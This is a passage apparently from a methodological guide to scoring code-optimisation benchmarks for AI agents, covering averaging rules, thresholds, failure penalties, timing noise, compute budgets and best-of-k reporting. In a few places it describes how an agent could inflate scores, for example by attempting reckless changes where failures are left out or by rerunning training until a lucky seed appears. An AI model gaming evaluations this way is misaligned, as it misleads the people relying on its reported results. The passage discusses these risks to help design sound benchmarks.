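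The arithmetic mean suits someone who gives each program a fixed time to run and wants as much work as possible from it, as with a simulation that can always use more steps. If each program runs for an hour, B's programs together do work that used to take 16 + 2 + 1 + 0.5 = 19.5 hours, while A's programs do work that used to take 8 hours.

The geometric mean treats equal proportional changes as equal, so doubling the speed of one program cancels out halving the speed of another. It doesn't correspond to total time or total work. Its main advantage is that the choice of baseline can't affect the ranking. If A's programs are the baseline, B's speedups are 8, 1, 0.5 and 0.25, with an arithmetic mean of 2.4. If B's programs are the baseline, A's speedups have an arithmetic mean of 1.8. Each agent is therefore faster than the other by the arithmetic mean, and slower by the harmonic mean. The geometric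 mean is 1 with either baseline.

Shetty and colleagues also considered a compromise when they designed GSO, a geometric mean with a penalty for uneven results. The score is exp(μ − γσ²/2), where μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the logarithms of the speedups and γ sets the size of the penalty. With γ = 1, B scores 0.86, but raising its best speedup from 16 to 64 would lower its score to 0.50. They rejected the measure because a large gain on one test shouldn't count against an agent.

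Averaging the share of runtime saved gives the same ranking as the harmonic mean, since the average saving is 1 − 1/H, where H is the harmonic mean. Accelerate Bench uses this average but counts a slowdown as no saving, which gives B 36% and A 50%. Liu and colleagues report both the average saving and the geometric mean for Accelerate Bench. Claude Sonnet 5.5 leads on average saving, with 67.4% to Claude Opus 5.5's 59.4%, but Opus leads on geometric mean, with 3.94 to Sonnet's 3.83. Kimi K3 is seventh by average saving and third by geometric mean. Savings can't exceed 100%, so going from a speedup of 10 to 20 adds only 5 percentage points, while going from 1 to 2 adds 50. The geometric mean gives both steps the same credit, which favours agents with a few very large speedups.

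### Counting tasks above a threshold

A benchmark can avoid averaging speedups by counting the tasks on which an agent was fast enough. Ouyang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *KernelBench*, introduced the best-known count of this kind for a set of 250 tasks about writing graphics-processor code. They wanted one measure that could compare a model that writes a few very fast correct programs with one that writes many slow ones. For N tasks, it is

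fast_p = (number of tasks with a correct result and a speedup above p) / N.

At p = 0, fast_p is the share of results that are correct, and at p = 1 it is the share that are both correct and faster than the original code. For the agents above, fast_1.5 is 100% for A and 50% for B, but fast_3 is 0% for A and 25% for B.

GSO's success measure has the same form, but its threshold is 95% of the human expert's speed instead of a multiple of the original code's speed. Shetty and colleagues (2025) also varied that percentage. Claude 4.0 succeeded on 70% of tasks when any correct result counted and on less than 5% at the 95% threshold.

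The choice of threshold can affect the ranking as much as the choice of mean. On Accelerate Bench, GPT-6.1 Terra ties for fourth among 16 agents when the threshold is a speedup of 1.25, which it reaches on 75% of tasks. When the threshold is 2, it comes last with 25%.

Small increases in the threshold can also remove most of the successes. *HPC-Bench* (Cui, Lim et al., 2026) asked language models without an agent harness to rewrite the slowest parts of scientific programs, and estimated the chance that at least one of three attempts would be correct and fast enough. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 on single-threaded code, this chance was 72% when the new version had to be no slower than the old one, and 17% when it had to be 1.5 times as fast.

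A threshold set exactly at the reference's speed is unreliable because timing varies between runs. *GPUPhysBench* therefore counts a program as faster only if its speedup over the reference is more than 1.05. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) reports that 13 of GSO's 102 reference solutions failed GSO's own tests, and attributes the failures to timing variation. An agent that reproduced every reference solution exactly might therefore score only about 87%.

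Plotting fast_p for every value of p avoids choosing a single p. If one agent's curve is never below another's, that agent can't rank lower by any of the three means, provided all these measures treat failures the same way. The curves for A and B cross at a speedup of 2, so which agent ranks higher depends on what the reader values.

### What a failure costs

Suppose a careful agent doubles the speed of ten programs, while a bolder one makes nine programs four times as fast and breaks the tenth. The careful agent scores 2 by every mean. The bolder agent's score depends on what speedup the benchmark assigns to the broken program:

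| Speedup assigned to the failure | Arithmetic | Geometric | Harmonic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.6 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 3.6 | 1.75 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 3.7 | 3.48 | 3.08 |
| task left out | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The bolder agent wins by all three means if a failure counts as 1 (no speedup), but loses by two of them if a failure counts as 0.001. Counting a failure as 0 works in an arithmetic mean, but in the other two a single failure makes the overall score 0, regardless of the agent's other results.

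Liu and colleagues count a failure as a speedup of 1, meaning no change, when they take the geometric mean across tasks. *AscendGYM* (2026), a benchmark of code for Huawei's AI processors, likewise keeps the original program when an agent finds no improvement. This is reasonable if the user's tests would catch the failure, since the user could then keep the old version. Cui and colleagues instead give a failure 0, so it scores below an unchanged program. They use arithmetic averages across tasks, so a single 0 doesn't reduce a model's whole score to 0, as it would in a geometric mean.

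Leaving out failed tasks is the most generous rule and the easiest to exploit, because an agent could try something reckless on every task and be scored only on the successes. *D2K-Bench* (2026) avoids this in one of its comparisons by including only models that were correct on all 26 tasks. This makes the comparison fair to those models but leaves the others unranked.

A bounded penalty can make failures count heavily without letting them dominate the combined score. *Nominate-then-Adjudicate*, a 2026 paper on tuning optimisation software, compares runtimes with the formula (old − new) / (old + new), which gives 0.5 to a program three times as fast and −0.5 to one three times as slow. A setting that finds no valid solution when the default finds one scores −1, the formula's limit as the new runtime grows. This penalty seems a good choice when a failure would do real harm.

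Designers also have to decide which failures are the agent's fault. The provider's safety system stopped three of Opus 5.5's runs on Accelerate Bench because it detected cybersecurity or biology content. Liu and colleagues replaced runs that infrastructure faults had interrupted, but they counted these three as failures. Opus 5.5 saved 65.6% of the runtime on its other 29 tasks, so counting the three as failures lowered its score by 6.2 points. This is the right decision for a customer, who would presumably face the same interruptions, but the lower score understates how well the model optimises code.

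### One set of agents, two leaderboards

*Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* is the most thorough check of how much these choices matter. In it, Chen and colleagues compared the public rankings on GSO and SWE-fficiency. Eight submissions appear on both leaderboards, which rank 9 of the 28 possible pairs in opposite order. GPT-5 is seventh on GSO and second on SWE-fficiency.

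In GSO, each task can affect the score by the same amount. SWE-fficiency divides the agent's speedup on each task by the expert's, raises any ratio below 0.001 to 0.001, and takes the harmonic mean of the ratios. This mean is the number of tasks divided by the sum of 1/r, where r is the ratio for each task. Matching the expert adds 1 to the sum and doubling the expert's speedup adds 0.5, but a ratio of 0.001 adds 1,000, which is more than the agent would add by matching the expert on all 497 other tasks.

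Ma and colleagues treat a failed submission as unchanged code, so a broken program can score higher than a correct one that runs slower than the original. An agent that leaves the code unchanged gets a lower ratio when the expert's speedup is larger. If the expert made the program about 750 times as fast, the ratio is about 0.0013. Claude Opus 4.5 has one result at that level, which accounts for 33.6% of the weight in the agent's total. Matching the expert on that task alone would raise its overall score from 0.225 to about 0.34.

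Results like this explain why each submission's ten worst tasks, 2% of the benchmark, carry well over half of the weight. Ma and colleagues chose the harmonic mean as the most appropriate average for speedup ratios. Here it compares total runtimes for someone who runs each program so often that the expert's versions would all take the same total time. But few people would run a program that often while it was still 750 times slower, so this workload seems a poor model of most users' needs.

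Chen and colleagues then raised the floor from 0.001 to 0.5. Beating the expert can reduce a task's contribution by at most 1, so they limited the extra cost of a bad result to 1 as well. The table compares the resulting ranks with the official ones:

| Submission | GSO rank | SWE-fficiency rank | Rank with floor at 0.5 | SWE-fficiency tasks faster than the expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 258 |
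| GPT-5.2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 259 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 212 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 4 | 7 | 4 | 235 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 164 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 | 6 | 6 | 185 |
| GPT-5 | 7 | 2 | 5 | 228 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8 | 8 | 8 | 38 |

With the higher floor, the ranking disagrees with GSO's on three pairs instead of nine, and the top four are the same. Much of the original disagreement seems to come from the penalty for a few very bad results. Applying GSO's kind of pass/fail rule to the SWE-fficiency results reduces the number of disagreements to six. Applying SWE-fficiency's rule to both benchmarks raises it to 11.

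Chen and colleagues don't propose 0.5 as the correct floor. One drawback is that Gemini 2.5 Pro's median ratio is 0.497, so about half of its results fall below the floor and count as equally bad. Severe slowdowns also deserve a penalty if the user would have to accept them. Still, a reader who sees one submission ranked above another on a benchmark of 498 tasks will probably assume that it did better on many of them, which need not be true under the official rule.

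### How many tasks a ranking needs

More tasks make a ranking more reliable only if differences between tasks are what made it unreliable. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, tested this on nearly 30,000 pass/fail results from nine agent benchmarks, covering 54 models and 13 harnesses. They define reliability as the share of the variation in scores that reflects lasting differences between the things being ranked. For a ranking of models on one benchmark, with t tasks and h harnesses, it is

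M / (M + T/t + H/h + E/(t × h)).

M is the variance due to lasting differences between models. T measures how much the models' relative strengths vary from task to task, H measures how much they vary from harness to harness, and E is the remaining noise. Adding tasks shrinks the terms that contain t but does not change H/h.

Suppose M, T and H are all 1 and E is 3. With 100 tasks and two harnesses, the reliability is 0.66, and even unlimited tasks would raise it only to 0.67. Running 50 tasks with four harnesses takes the same number of runs and gives 0.78.

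The real benchmarks behave much like this. Hardy and colleagues estimate that adding unlimited tasks to a benchmark would raise the reliability of its model rankings by at most about 0.10. On Online-Mind2Web, a set of 300 web-browsing tasks, reliability would rise from 0.148 to 0.153. Spreading the same number of tasks over all nine benchmarks helps much more, raising the projected reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75, because a model's advantage on any one benchmark then counts for less. About 14 tasks from each benchmark would give a reliability of 0.71 and cost roughly $8,000, compared with more than $47,000 for the full set. When they drew 15 tasks per benchmark at random, the rankings had an average correlation of 0.93 with the ranking from the full set.

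Rankings are much more reliable when they compare particular combinations of model and harness, because differences between harnesses then count as part of what the benchmark measures. Reliability ranges from 0.935 to 0.994, and the lowest figure comes from a benchmark with only 33 tasks. However, these figures describe the whole field, which is easy to put in rough order when it includes very weak models, so 33 tasks may still be too few to separate the two best agents.

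Improvement scores may need more tasks than pass/fail scores, because a few extreme results can dominate them. A common measure of the effective number of tasks is 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights. SWE-fficiency has 498 tasks, but one task has 33.6% of the weight in Opus 4.5's score, which by itself puts the effective number below nine.

Accelerate Bench weights all tasks equally, but with only 32 tasks, the gaps between agents' scores are uncertain. Liu and colleagues put Opus 5.5 between 0.1 and 18.2 points ahead of GPT-6.1 Sol, and they couldn't tell apart any agents ranked next to each other below those two. Such an interval narrows with the square root of the number of tasks. If the interval between Sol and GPT-6 Astra is about as wide, confirming the 2-point gap between them would take roughly 650 tasks, before accounting for variation between repeated runs.

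### What to publish besides the ranking

The most useful addition is a file with the old runtime, the new runtime and the correctness verdict for every task and agent. Readers could then recompute the ranking with another mean, threshold or failure rule, as Chen and colleagues did. Readers who know how often they run each kind of program could also calculate the total time they would save, which is more relevant to them than any standard mean.

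Few readers will do this, so the main results should include the share of correct submissions, the fast_p curve and the largest weight of any task or group of ten tasks. Chen and colleagues also recommend marking the tasks whose reference solutions hold up on several machines. The leaderboard should give an uncertainty range for each gap between neighbouring entries. It should also state whether it ranks models or combinations of model and harness, since the evidence can be much stronger for one ranking than for the other.

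If a speed benchmark has to lead with one number, the geometric mean is probably the best default, with failures counted as a speedup of 1. The choice of baseline can't change the ranking, and one disastrous result can't ruin an agent's score. But counting failures this way makes them look harmless, so the share of correct submissions should appear right next to the mean.

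## Measurement noise and the smallest improvement that counts

Each reported runtime is one sample from a range of possible values. Timing the same program again gives a slightly different number, moving it to another machine can give a very different one, and running the same agent again usually produces a different program. Readers who see a speedup of 1.04, or a 2-point gap between two agents, need to know which of these could explain it, because each has a different remedy. Timing a program a hundred times gives a precise runtime for that program on that machine, but doesn't show whether the agent could write it again.

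### Timing the program again, or running the agent again

Liu and colleagues measured two of these kinds of variation on Accelerate Bench, the set of 32 scientific programs. They ran GPT-6 Astra and Hy4-Preview on the tasks three times, froze 173 of the resulting programs, and ran the private verifier on each one two more times.

| | GPT-6 Astra | Hy4-Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Programs judged again | 96 | 77 |
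| Typical variation in one program's speedup | 3.0% | 3.2% |
| Programs whose correctness verdict changed | 3 | 7 |
| Standard deviation of the overall score, same programs judged again | 1.45 points | 1.57 points |
| Standard deviation of the overall score, agent run again | 2.48 points | 4.42 points |

A 3% error on every program would move an average over 32 tasks by only about 0.3 points, so most of the 1.5 points must come from a minority of programs with much larger swings. Ten of these programs changed verdict between the two judgments. Seven passed the accuracy check in only one, and three ran successfully in only one. If one program that saves 60% of the runtime fails its check, the overall score drops by almost 2 points.

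If the errors are independent, their variances add, so we can estimate how much each remedy would help. For Astra, about a third of the variance between runs comes from variation in judging the same programs. Timing its programs enough times to eliminate that variation would reduce the standard deviation from 2.5 points to about 2.0, while averaging three runs of the agent would reduce it to 1.4. For Hy4-Preview, unlimited timing would reduce it only from 4.4 points to 4.1, while averaging three runs would reduce it to 2.6. These figures are rough because they come from three runs per agent. Liu and colleagues' interval for Astra's share of variance from judging extends from 7% to more than 100%.

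Results on individual tasks vary much more. Budanaz, Paleari and colleagues (2026) ran two models 20 times each on four of the 722 small computing kernels in *HPCAgent-Bench*. On one kernel, Qwen3.8-27B used four different algorithms, and its results ranged from about half to 100 times the original speed. Minimizing the randomness in the model's choice of words narrowed the range to between 1.8 and 11 times. On another kernel, the results barely varied. Budanaz and colleagues think this is because the starting code already ran in parallel, so the agents had only small adjustments left to make.

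Suppose a researcher compares two agent setups on n kernels, with one run per kernel, and σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm of the speedup between identical runs. The smallest ratio of speedups that the comparison will detect four times out of five is roughly

exp(2.8 × σ × √(2/n)).

In four of the eight groups of runs that Budanaz and colleagues examined, σ was between 0.45 and 1.03. With 40 kernels, the smallest detectable ratio is then 1.3 to 1.9, close to their own estimate of 1.3 to 2.0. Detecting a 10% difference would take about 350 to 1,800 kernels. Many papers report improvements of this size after one run on a few dozen tasks.

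### Expert changes on four machines

*Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* tested how well speedups hold up on different machines by replaying the 740 expert changes that serve as references in GSO, SWE-Perf and SWE-fficiency. Chen and colleagues replayed each change three times on each of four types of Google Cloud machine, with Intel and AMD processors that Google introduced between 2019 and 2025. All four types had 64 virtual processors and 256 GB of memory. A reference passed only if all 12 replays met its benchmark's own rule for including a task.

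| Benchmark | Expert changes | Faster than the original in all 12 replays | Met the benchmark's own rule in all 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSO | 102 | 91 | 39 |
| SWE-Perf | 140 | 48 | 11 |
| SWE-fficiency | 498 | 470 | 411 |

The figure for GSO looks worse than it is because the benchmark generally requires a speedup of 1.2 on every selected test. A task with ten tests therefore has to pass 120 checks over 12 replays. If each check had an independent 99% chance of passing, only 30% of such tasks would pass all 120. Most of the GSO references that failed were still faster than the original code every time, but not always by enough to meet the threshold.

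SWE-Perf has a more serious problem because its median expert change cut the runtime by only 0.03%. Its measurements were the steadiest of the three, with a typical standard deviation of 1.41 percentage points across replays, compared with 2.41 for SWE-fficiency and 3.81 for GSO. But the effect is so small that the new code will still look slower than the old in 49% of replays, and telling the effect from zero would take about 9,000 replays. On GSO, the median change cuts the runtime by 54%, which is 14 times the spread, so the larger measurement errors rarely matter.

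SWE-Perf therefore needs heavier tests, and quieter machines would help it little. Le, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Code Performance Benchmarks for LLMs*, found the same weakness in four older benchmarks of short Python functions. On 1,538 tasks, they timed the standard solution and the supposedly faster one 30 times each, and only 94 (6.11%) of the supposedly faster solutions were significantly faster. Of 308 failures they examined by hand, 99 contained no meaningful improvement. One of these programs only reordered its conditions, and it was probably labelled faster because of noise, since that benchmark had timed each program once. The other 209 failures contained changes that should have helped, but the test inputs were too small to show it. When Le and colleagues generated heavier tests, about a quarter of the 1,345 tasks they retested showed a significant gain.

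Results were better for agents' own answers, which Budanaz and colleagues moved from an AMD machine to one with NVIDIA hardware. Between 93% and 99% of the answers stayed correct, depending on the programming language, and the ranking of speedups across kernels had a correlation of at least 0.84 with the original. That excludes answers with code for one particular device, which made up 29% of those in C. The size of the speedups carried over less well than their order, since the average speedup in C was 1.61 times as large on the new machine. *PERFOPT-Bench* (2026) seems right to describe each speedup as an "environment-conditioned claim", one that depends on the hardware, compiler and workload.

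### The best of ten measurements

Suppose an agent writes ten versions of a program, none really faster than the original, and times each once. The timing errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3%, about the variation on Accelerate Bench. Each version is as likely to look slower as faster, but the agent keeps the one that looks fastest.

For the best version to show a gain below x, all ten must show a gain below x. The probability of that is Φ(x/3%)¹⁰, where Φ(z) is the chance that a normal error is less than z standard deviations above zero. It reaches one half at x = 4.5%, and the average gain of the best version is 1.54 standard deviations, or 4.6%. The false gain grows slowly with the number of versions, but it never stops growing:

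| Versions timed | Average apparent gain of the best |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0% |
| 2 | 1.7% |
| 10 | 4.6% |
| 100 | 7.5% |
| 1,000 | 9.7% |

Measuring the chosen version again removes the bias. The agent chose that version partly because its measurement error was favourable, so the original errors of chosen versions are positive on average. The error in the new measurement didn't affect the choice, so it averages zero and doesn't bias the measured gain. This works only if the benchmark accepts the new number even when it is worse, because keeping the better of the two would bring the bias back. PERFRACE, for example, scores the best valid speedup so far, and a rule like that needs a fresh timing of the winning version.

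The new measurement gives an accurate score for the version the agent submits, but it can't correct a bad choice of version. If one version is truly 2% faster and another is no faster, an agent that times each once will choose the wrong one about 32% of the time.

Accelerate Bench and HPCAgent-Bench both take a fresh final measurement on new inputs, which removes gains from tuning to inputs the agent has already seen. In HPCAgent-Bench, the agent can check its speed as often as it likes on inputs from one secret seed, but the final grade uses inputs from another. Budanaz and colleagues recommend allowing only one final submission when comparing agents.

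Scoring rules can also count noise as improvement. When Liu and colleagues submitted all 32 programs unchanged, the measured speedups ranged from 0.923 to 1.017, with a median of 0.999. The overall score should have been zero but was 0.40%, because the benchmark counts slowdowns as zero, so errors that lower the score can't offset those that raise it. An error of this size hardly matters when agents score between 25% and 67%, but it would matter on a benchmark of tiny gains. Benchmark builders face a similar problem when they screen many code changes and keep those with a measured gain above some minimum, since some may pass by luck. This may explain a few of SWE-Perf's failures, but its builders timed each test 20 times, so luck alone can hardly account for 129 of them.

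### Warm-up, repetition and thresholds

The obvious remedy for timing noise is to measure more often. If one timing has a standard deviation of σ, and the baseline and the submission each get n timings, the difference between their averages has a standard error of σ√(2/n). For a gain of Δ to be twice that error, n must be about

8 × (σ/Δ)².

With 3% measurement noise, one timing of each version of a program is enough to detect a 10% gain, but you need three of each to detect a 5% gain, 18 for a 2% gain and 72 for a 1% gain. If each run lasts five minutes, timing both versions 72 times takes 12 hours.

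Sarıkayak, Ghonim and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Opt*, a benchmark of 102 expert optimisations in Python libraries, save time by stopping once a measurement is precise enough. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Estimate how long the function takes, then group enough calls together for each sample to last about 0.3 seconds, so that the timer's resolution doesn't matter.
2. Warm up until the last four runtimes vary by less than 8%, with a limit of 12 calls. The first calls are often slow because the program is still loading libraries and filling caches.
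3. Take between 5 and 12 samples, each the median of its group of calls. Stop when the 90% confidence interval is no wider than 10% of the average, or after 30 seconds.
4. Repeat everything in fresh containers, because the layout of memory and the state of the processor can differ between containers. More timings inside one container would not average those differences out.

Sarıkayak and colleagues then divide the measured change by the widest of four confidence intervals, which cover variation within and between containers for both the baseline and the submission. The change counts only if this signal-to-noise ratio exceeds 2. If the intervals are 3%, 4%, 4% and 6% wide, an improvement must exceed 12% to count. If the widest is 10%, it must exceed 20%. By this standard, 93.1% of the expert changes improve the runtime.

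A strict threshold is a good way to choose references, because a task with a doubtful reference distorts every later score. It is less obviously right for scoring agents. If an agent saves a real 8% on each of 50 tasks, the improvement would be clear in the average, but a 12% threshold would score each gain as zero.

HPCAgent-Bench uses a gentler rule, comparing the two sets of runtimes with a rank test that measures how consistently one program's runs beat the other's. If the difference is significant at the 10% level, the measured speedup counts, even if it is below 1 (a slowdown). Otherwise the speedup counts as 1. Because the test checks for a difference in whichever direction the measurements point, about a fifth of inputs with no real change will still receive a small credit or penalty, but these mostly cancel in the average.

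### Fixed hardware and longer tests

Repetition helps less when other programs compete for the same processor. In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ranked programs against a fixed list of human solutions while the same machine was training a model. When they timed unchanged code again, its rank moved by 41.2 percentile points on average. They could not correct these timings afterwards, so they moved the tests to a separate cluster that isolates each program. Timings on that cluster still drifted as the service changed. Correcting for the drift raised the correlation between old and new timings from 0.54 to 0.96.

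Liu and colleagues reserve four or eight physical processor cores for each Accelerate Bench task and run the original program and the submission alternately. If the machine slows down for ten minutes, both programs slow down and the ratio of their running times hardly changes. However, a score from one kind of machine may not hold on another. SWE-Opt's measurements all come from one laptop, so its carefully computed intervals do not account for the differences between machines that Chen and colleagues found.

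Improving a program can also make it harder to time. Chambon and colleagues model a measured runtime as

measured time = true time × (1 + proportional error) + fixed error.

Some timing errors, such as a delay in starting the program, stay the same size however long the program runs. A delay of 50 milliseconds adds 0.5% to a ten-second run. If an agent makes that program 100 times as fast, the same delay adds 50%. This may be why one optimised program on Accelerate Bench varied by 34% between timings, while the original varied by 3.5%. Noise estimated only from the original program can therefore be far too low.

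A timing error of fixed size matters less in a longer test. *PerfArena* (Rua, Mersha and colleagues, 2026) compares programs in seven languages and uses inputs large enough that a C++ program runs for at least about a second. The inputs can't be much larger, because the Python programs have to complete all their repetitions within 20 minutes, and on one problem the typical Python solution takes 51 times as long as the C++ one. Of 1,973 short contest problems, *PerfArena* kept only 99, after removing those whose solutions ran too fast to time or whose fast and slow solutions barely differed in speed. An agent can complete fewer tests in eight hours when each one takes longer.

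### Counting instructions instead of seconds

A benchmark can avoid most timing noise by counting the instructions that the processor carries out. *COFFE* (2025), a benchmark of code efficiency, justifies this with a standard formula:

runtime = number of instructions × clock cycles per instruction × time per cycle.

If another program delays the one under test, the runtime rises but the instruction count stays the same. The number of cycles per instruction depends on the program too, because a processor that has to wait for data from main memory can spend hundreds of cycles on one instruction. *COFFE* therefore oversimplifies by treating the instruction count as the only part of the runtime formula that depends on the program, and the rest as depending on the machine.

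Suppose a program executes 10 billion instructions at an average of half a cycle each on a processor that runs 4 billion cycles per second, so it takes 1.25 seconds. An agent replaces some of the arithmetic with a large table of precomputed answers, which cuts the count to 6 billion instructions. The table doesn't fit in the processor's fast memory, so the average instruction now takes 1.5 cycles and the program takes 2.25 seconds. The instruction count has improved by a factor of 1.67, but the program runs at little more than half its old speed.

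*Synthesizing Performance Constraints for Evaluating and Improving Code Efficiency* (2025) reports different improvements depending on whether programs are measured by instruction count or runtime. On one set of ordinary tests, programs rewritten by a code-optimising model had an average improvement of 1.32 by instruction count but 0.93 by runtime, meaning they were slower on average. With heavier tests, the figures were 1.62 and 1.18. For another version of the model, 4.4% of programs improved by at least 10% by instruction count, compared with 56.5% by runtime. Timing noise on short tests may explain part of these gaps, but neither measure can clearly substitute for the other.

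Instruction counts also miss the gains from parallelism, one of the most useful optimisations. A program that splits its work over eight processor cores may run almost eight times faster while executing about as many instructions as before. Counting works best for small single-threaded programs and as a quick check for an agent between proper timings. If users care about waiting less, the final score should still be in seconds.

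### When the objective is a model's loss

A trained model's loss, the average error of its predictions, is noisy for different reasons. It depends on the choice of test examples and on the randomness of training, which usually starts from random weights and takes the data in a random order. Testing the same model again on the same examples gives almost exactly the same number, so repeating the measurement doesn't reduce this uncertainty.

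If a model answers 70% of 1,000 test questions correctly, its score has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points, and repeating the test does not reduce it. Comparing two models on the same questions removes some of this error because both get the same hard questions. Reducing it further requires more questions.

How a benchmark treats training luck should depend on what the agent submits. If the agent submits a finished model, as in CompressionBench, a lucky training run produces a model that really is better, and a test on fresh examples is enough to confirm it. But if it submits a training method, as in AI4AI-Bench, the same luck is noise, because the next person to use the method won't get it. An agent that reruns its script until a good random seed comes up will then look better than its method deserves. If the loss varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.005, the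 best of ten runs will have a loss about 0.008 below the average, even if the method is no better. To score a method, the benchmark therefore has to do a new training run with a seed that the agent didn't choose.

Repeating a training run takes much more computing than timing a program again. By the formula for repeated timings, detecting an improvement as large as the variation between seeds takes eight training runs of each method. If one run takes four hours, comparing two methods takes 64 hours of computing. Hardware can also affect the loss when the training limit is set in hours, because a faster processor completes more training steps in that time.

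Repeating the agent's whole attempt captures random variation in both training and the agent's search, but it takes even more computing time. FrontierSWE, whose tasks include training a weather-forecasting model, allows 20 hours for each of its five attempts per task. Based on Epoch AI's figures, its 34 tasks could take up to 3,400 hours per model tested. If scores are normally distributed, the best of five attempts averages 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, so an agent with more variable scores can lead on best attempts even when a more consistent agent has a higher average.

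## Time, compute and number of attempts

A pass/fail task ends once the agent passes, but an agent on an improvement-scored task can usually do a little better with more time, computing power or attempts. The agent's result is therefore a curve of score against budget, and a published score is one point on that curve. When two agents' curves cross, which agent ranks first depends on the budget.

### Two curves that cross

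Suppose two agents, one quick and one patient, attempt the compression task, which has a baseline of 30.0 MB and a reference of 24.0 MB. After h hours, the quick agent's linear score is 0.80 + 0.05 log₂ h, and the patient agent's is 0.30 + 0.20 log₂ h.

| Hours | Quick agent | Patient agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 (25.2 MB) | 0.30 (28.2 MB) |
| 4 | 0.90 (24.6 MB) | 0.70 (25.8 MB) |
| 8 | 0.95 (24.3 MB) | 0.90 (24.6 MB) |
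| 16 | 1.00 (24.0 MB) | 1.10 (23.4 MB) |
| 64 | 1.10 (23.4 MB) | 1.50 (21.0 MB) |

The curves cross at about ten hours, so a benchmark with an eight-hour budget would rank the quick agent first, and one with a 16-hour budget would rank the patient agent first.

Comparing how long agents take to reach a fixed result has the same problem, because the ranking depends on the result chosen. The quick agent reaches 24.6 MB in 4 hours and the patient agent in 8, but to reach 24.0 MB the quick agent needs 16 hours and the patient agent about 11. METR (2026) reviews many such measures and considers the score at one budget sufficient only if the curves of score against budget flatten early. If they keep rising, the score gained per doubling of the budget is worth reporting too. It is 0.05 for the quick agent and 0.20 for the patient agent.

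The least compute-intensive way to trace a curve of score against time is to record the best result so far during one long run. However, an agent that expects to work for a week may spend the first day on groundwork, so its score after eight hours can be lower than if it had known it had only eight. METR recommends telling both agents and people their budget and the scoring rule, though nobody knows how much this affects scores. The budget should also count everything the agent uses, including the experiments it runs, and not only its tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

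### RE-Bench in 2024

In 2024, Wijk and colleagues compared agents with human experts on the seven machine-learning tasks of RE-Bench and found that the two groups' score curves cross. The tasks include writing a faster kernel for a graphics processor, speeding up a training script, and predicting the best settings for a large training run from small experiments. Each agent and expert had a machine with one to six NVIDIA H100 processors. On each task, the starting solution scores 0 and a strong reference solution scores 1.

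Sixty-one experts made 71 attempts of eight hours each. They scored above 0 in 82% of them and matched or beat the reference in 24%. The agents used OpenAI's o1-preview and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, each in two harnesses. With a total of two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours the experts scored slightly higher than the best agents, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the best agent.

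For budgets beyond eight hours, Wijk and colleagues took the best result from several independent experts, so the 32-hour score is the best of four people's eight-hour attempts. The human curve shows one person's progress up to eight hours and the benefit of choosing among people after that. Someone who worked on one solution for 32 hours might have done better or worse.

The agents' early lead probably came from their speed. They produced and tested solutions more than ten times as fast as the experts, who presumably needed much of the first two hours to understand the problem. Most of the agents' solutions scored close to 0, but a few were excellent. On the kernel task, both models found solutions that beat those of all nine experts who tried it.

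Later models have done much better. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) gives results for five of the seven tasks, leaving out two that need internet access. Gemini 3 Pro had 16 two-hour attempts at each task, which also adds up to 32 hours. It scored about twice as high as the Gemini 2.5 models on two tasks and about the same on the other three. Its overall score was still well below the level at which Google would raise an alert about automated AI research.

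METR's pass/fail results on these tasks cover more models. In its run logs, compiled by Stanford AIMS Lab, o1-preview passed in 1% of runs, GPT-5 in 38%, Claude Opus 4.5 in 62% and Claude Opus 4.6 in 97%. A single run of Claude Opus 4.6, from early 2026, almost always matched what an average expert achieves in a working day, so the 2024 finding no longer describes the best agents. But pass rates don't show where the curves cross now, or whether the best of four experts would still win.

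### Best, average and worst runs

Benchmarks can summarise repeated runs in three ways. The *mean* is the average score of a single run. The *best-of-k* score is the highest of k runs, and the *worst-of-k* score is the lowest. With n recorded runs in rising order of score, s₁ to sₙ, the expected best of k is

Σ C(i−1, k−1) × sᵢ / C(n, k),

where the sum runs over all n scores and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The formula averages the highest score over every possible group of k runs, so the estimate doesn't depend on which k runs happened to come first.

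Suppose a steady agent scores 0.5, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.7 in five runs, while an erratic one scores 0, 0, 0.2, 0.8 and 1.5.

| | Mean | Best of 2 | Best of 5 | Worst of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady agent | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Erratic agent | 0.50 | 0.88 | 1.50 | 0 |

The mean is the relevant score for a buyer who will run the agent once and use whatever it produces. Best-of-k is more relevant if the buyer can measure every result and keep the best, but the buyer then pays for k runs. With two runs, the erratic agent is already the better choice here. Worst-of-k matters to a buyer who can't easily check the work, or for whom one bad result would be expensive.

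Someone assessing whether an agent could do something dangerous should usually prefer best-of-k with a large k, because an attacker may need only one success and a determined attacker will try again. The mean could make a rare but serious ability look negligible. If the danger is that an agent will damage a system it maintains, the assessor should examine the worst runs instead.

Best-of-k also assumes that somebody can tell which run was best. In one RE-Bench task, the agent predicts settings for a large training run but can't see its score, so it can't choose its best attempt. Google DeepMind therefore used the mean for that task and the best of 16 for the others. Even when scores are visible, picking the highest of several noisy scores favors lucky runs, so the chosen run needs to be scored again.

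### One long run or many short ones

A 32-hour budget allows one long run or 16 short ones. In a long run, the agent can build on what it has learned, while separate runs give it several chances to start in a better direction. Chi, Hong and colleagues (2026) compared these uses of a budget in *Frontier-Eng*, a benchmark of 47 engineering tasks. One task is to charge a battery as quickly as possible without overheating or degrading it. At each step, the agent proposes a design, and a simulator checks whether it is valid and scores it. Invalid designs also use up steps.

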